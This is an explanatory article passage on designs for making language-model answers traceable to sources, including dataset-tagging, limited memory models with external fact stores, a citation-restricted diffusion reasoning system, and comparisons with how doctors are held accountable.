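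The extra text was seven times as long as the original documents, but the model needed no search when it answered. A comparable retrieval system read about 130 times as many tokens per question. Citations kept improving as the researchers added more text, and larger models did better, so these percentages could probably be raised. But the model still predicts each title, and even a correct title may not name the document it drew on. The model had already seen much of Wikipedia in its original training and got 20 per cent of its Wikipedia citations right before it had studied any of the labelled documents.

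Tracing an answer to a dataset is easier than tracing it to a single document. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models with eight billion weights on five datasets, including medical conversations and questions about fictional authors. When a developer adds a special token to the prompt, the model follows its answer with a tag naming the source dataset. The tag was right about 96 per cent of the time, and a separate small model that only classified the finished answers was right about 98 per cent of the time. The five datasets differ so much that the tag may reflect an answer's subject more than where the model learned it. The tag could still help a developer find which dataset to repair, but a patient could not use it to check a dose, because it does not identify a document.

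### Keeping facts outside the weights

"Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio" contains two kinds of knowledge. That people are born on some date and in some place is useful in countless other sentences, while the date and the town are useful in very few. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to leave the first kind in the weights and move the second into a database. Researchers now call the result a limited memory language model. It works in four steps:

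1. A language model marks the specific facts in the training text and copies them into a database, for example as "Napoleon, birth date: August 15th, 1769".
2. During pretraining, the software leaves the tokens of each marked fact out of the loss, so training doesn't reward the model for memorising them.
3. The model does learn to write a database query at the point where a fact belongs.
4. When it answers a question, software runs the query and inserts the result, and the model continues from there.

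The model had 382 million weights and 54.6 million stored facts, and 31.9 per cent of the statements in the biographies it wrote were supported. An ordinary model of the same size and with the same training scored 14.0 per cent, and Llama 2, with seven billion weights, scored 34.0 per cent.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to fit every fact into a subject and a relation. The model produces a special token where a fact belongs, and software uses the model's internal numbers at that point to find the best match among 240 million phrases from Wikipedia. Each phrase has a pointer to its source document. A version with 360 million weights, trained on a large collection of webpages, scored 21.7 per cent on SimpleQA Verified, a hard test of what models know without looking things up. That is about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5, although those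 models had to rely on their weights alone.

Feldman and colleagues also switched the store off, to see how much the model still knew. These are the results for a version of the same size trained only on Wikipedia, in per cent:

| Test | Ordinary model of the same size | With the store | Store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA (less well-known subjects) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
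| SimpleQA Verified (hard questions) | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx (completing a statement) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore (writing biographies) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the facts have moved from the weights to the store. The store clearly supplies most of the correct answers, but the table is weaker evidence that the weights no longer hold the facts. On the first three tests, the model without its store did almost as well as an ordinary model trained on the facts, and on biographies it did better. Only on T-REx did it do much worse than the ordinary model. They acknowledge that some facts stay in the weights despite the training method.

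This design still makes much more of an answer traceable than the others do. The special tokens show which phrases came from the store, and each of those phrases can be traced to a document. A shop that kept its refund period in such a store could change it from 30 days to 14 by editing one entry. It could also test whether the old figure remained in the weights by deleting the entry and asking again. In a standard test of forgetting, deleting entries removed facts about invented authors without making the model worse at anything else.

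A pointer can lead to a fact that doesn't fit the question. Most of the model's errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong phrase, and it sometimes failed to look anything up. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 percentage points. Developers must also mark every fact in the training text and run the finished model over the whole collection to build the store. If they train the model further, its internal numbers change and may no longer match the store. Feldman and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

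### Refusing any step without evidence

The strictest way to keep answers traceable is to let a system output only stored text. A search engine that only displays passages comes close. Readers can trace every word, but the system can't answer a question that no passage answers directly. It can also mislead by selecting the wrong passage, such as one giving an adult dose when the question is about a child.

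*An Interaction Language Model* (Ganguly, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can combine sources, but only through steps that have stored evidence. It covers diffusion, the spreading of molecules through gases, liquids and porous solids. A user gives it a cause and an effect, and it has to supply the steps between them. To build it, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read scientific papers paragraph by paragraph and list which phenomena lead to which. The resulting graph has 635 links among 782 phenomena, drawn from 145 papers, and stores up to three supporting paragraphs for each link.

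Given "temperature gradient" and "mass transfer", the system answers that a temperature gradient drives diffusion, which drives mass transfer. Twelve paragraphs support the first step and five support the second. If the graph has no ready path, a small neural network proposes one, and software rejects the proposed path unless every step is a link in the graph.

On 36 ordinary questions, the system passed 34 (94.4 per cent) and Claude Opus 4.7, working without the graph, passed 33 (91.7 per cent). All of the system's accepted steps had paragraph-level evidence, compared with 4 of Claude's 568 steps across the whole evaluation (0.70 per cent). This comparison exaggerates the difference, because only evidence from the system's own graph counted. The system was allowed to use nothing else, which guaranteed its 100 per cent, while Claude had never seen the graph and named phenomena in its own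 words. In a sample of 58 of Claude's steps, 81 per cent cited real laws, textbooks or papers. The pass rates also can't have measured quite the same thing, because the graph check would have rejected nearly all of Claude's answers.

The refusals are stronger evidence for the design. Ganguly and colleagues wrote 31 questions for which the graph lacked the necessary links. Claude answered all of them, while the system refused 26. Adding Claude as a final referee raised the refusals to 29, but its judgements cannot be traced to source paragraphs. It also rejected good answers, and the pass rate on ordinary questions fell to 80.6 per cent.

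A refusal means only that the graph contains no evidence, so a system limited to 635 links cannot distinguish a false claim from a true one that its papers do not mention. One of the 31 questions asked how a surface reaction leads to adsorption, in which molecules stick to a surface, although molecules usually stick before they react. Claude replied that the reaction uses up molecules near the surface, which draws in more, and these then stick. Ganguly and colleagues count this as a fabrication, but it seems a reasonable account of what happens after the reaction.

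The narrow domain also explains much of the success. When questions used synonyms, misspellings or unrelated terms, the system behaved correctly in 43.6 per cent of cases and Claude in 84.6 per cent. The system handled only one of 14 synonyms, such as "apparent viscosity" for "viscosity". When the researchers replaced its neural network with a simple table of how often one phenomenon follows another, it still passed 33 of the 36 ordinary questions. The graph therefore accounts for most of the system's performance, and building a similar one for all the subjects people ask chatbots about would be an enormous task.

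### What stays in the weights

Critics of these designs can object that a database holds facts but not the ability to use them. The weights still determine how a model interprets a question, what it looks up, how it combines the results and when it treats the evidence as sufficient. Part of every answer would therefore remain untraceable, however large the database.

The experiments largely support this. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) describes tests of kNN-LM on 22 datasets, with base models of seven to eight billion weights. The store helped with memory tasks, but the systems struggled with reasoning tasks, and their correct answers often came from accidental patterns. Feldman and colleagues' model encodes its choice of what to look up as a list of numbers that nobody can read. Even in the diffusion system, no paragraph supports the decision to join two steps. One paper may show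 that pressure compresses a material and another that compression changes a material's structure, but the two materials may be different.

Traceability matters more for some answers than for others. Huang and Chang suggest that models, like scholars, should cite specific facts but not common knowledge, such as the Earth's orbit around the Sun. They also suggest that summaries and translations may need no citation beyond the text the user supplied. Inferences often need no source either, because a reader can check a subtraction or a proof without knowing how the model produced it.

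Judgement is the hardest part of an answer to trace. For the two-year-old who needed meropenem, a database could supply the published doses, the child's weight and the effect of the blood-filtering machine. Someone still has to decide how to weigh them, and there may be no document that covers a child with that combination of problems. A pointer to a source or a calculation can't show whether the model weighed them well.

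### Human experts can't trace their judgement either

A doctor choosing that dose could not name every lecture, textbook and patient that shaped the decision, and nobody asks for this. Doctors are still accountable. They have to pass examinations, record their findings and prescriptions, and give reasons that colleagues can criticise. If a patient comes to harm, a regulator or court can examine the decision. On this view, an untraceable judgement is acceptable if other people can test it and someone answers for the result.

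The comparison with doctors is fair for tracing, but models lack some of what makes relying on doctors work. A model can't lose a licence, and its provider can replace it quickly, so a person or company has to answer for what it does. A widely used model can also repeat the same mistake in thousands of hospitals at once, while a doctor's blind spot harms only that doctor's patients. Models' explanations of their own decisions are often wrong, but doctors' explanations can be wrong too, so the two differ less in this respect than they first appear to.

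In other ways, models are easier to examine than people. An auditor can give a saved model the same case a thousand times, changing only the child's weight, and see how the recommended dose changes. A doctor tested this way would remember the earlier cases.

The comparison also does not excuse missing sources for specific facts. A hospital accepts that clinical judgement has no citable source, but it still expects a doctor to look up an unfamiliar dose and be able to say where it came from. Limited memory models make roughly the same distinction between knowledge that has a citable source and knowledge that doesn't.

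### Why developers mostly add retrieval to standard models

Leading developers have mostly kept the standard design and connected it to a search tool, probably in part because this is less risky. A fact store like Zhao and colleagues' has to be part of pretraining, the most expensive stage. Their largest model had about a thousandth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B, so a developer who tried the design at full scale might find out only after pretraining that it made the model worse. Search can be added to a finished model and removed if it doesn't help.

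A search tool can also find documents that a model trained to name its sources cannot cite because they were not in its training data, such as a page published this morning or a customer's private files. Zhao and colleagues accept that retrieval is better suited to long or unstructured material. In their comparison, a small standard model with retrieval completed 75.8 per cent of the T-REx statements correctly, against 58.7 per cent for their model, although their model wrote more accurate biographies. Silvello considers citation at the time of answering the most tractable place to start, because the sources are then available to the system.

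Secrecy is probably another reason, because citing training documents would disclose some of the training data in every answer. Citing search results discloses much less, since the pages are already public or belong to the customer.

Developers could use the other designs alongside search. Huang and colleagues found that combining citations from the weights with citations from retrieved pages generally worked best, especially when the search returned poor results. Feldman and colleagues found that retrieval and their fact store complement each other.
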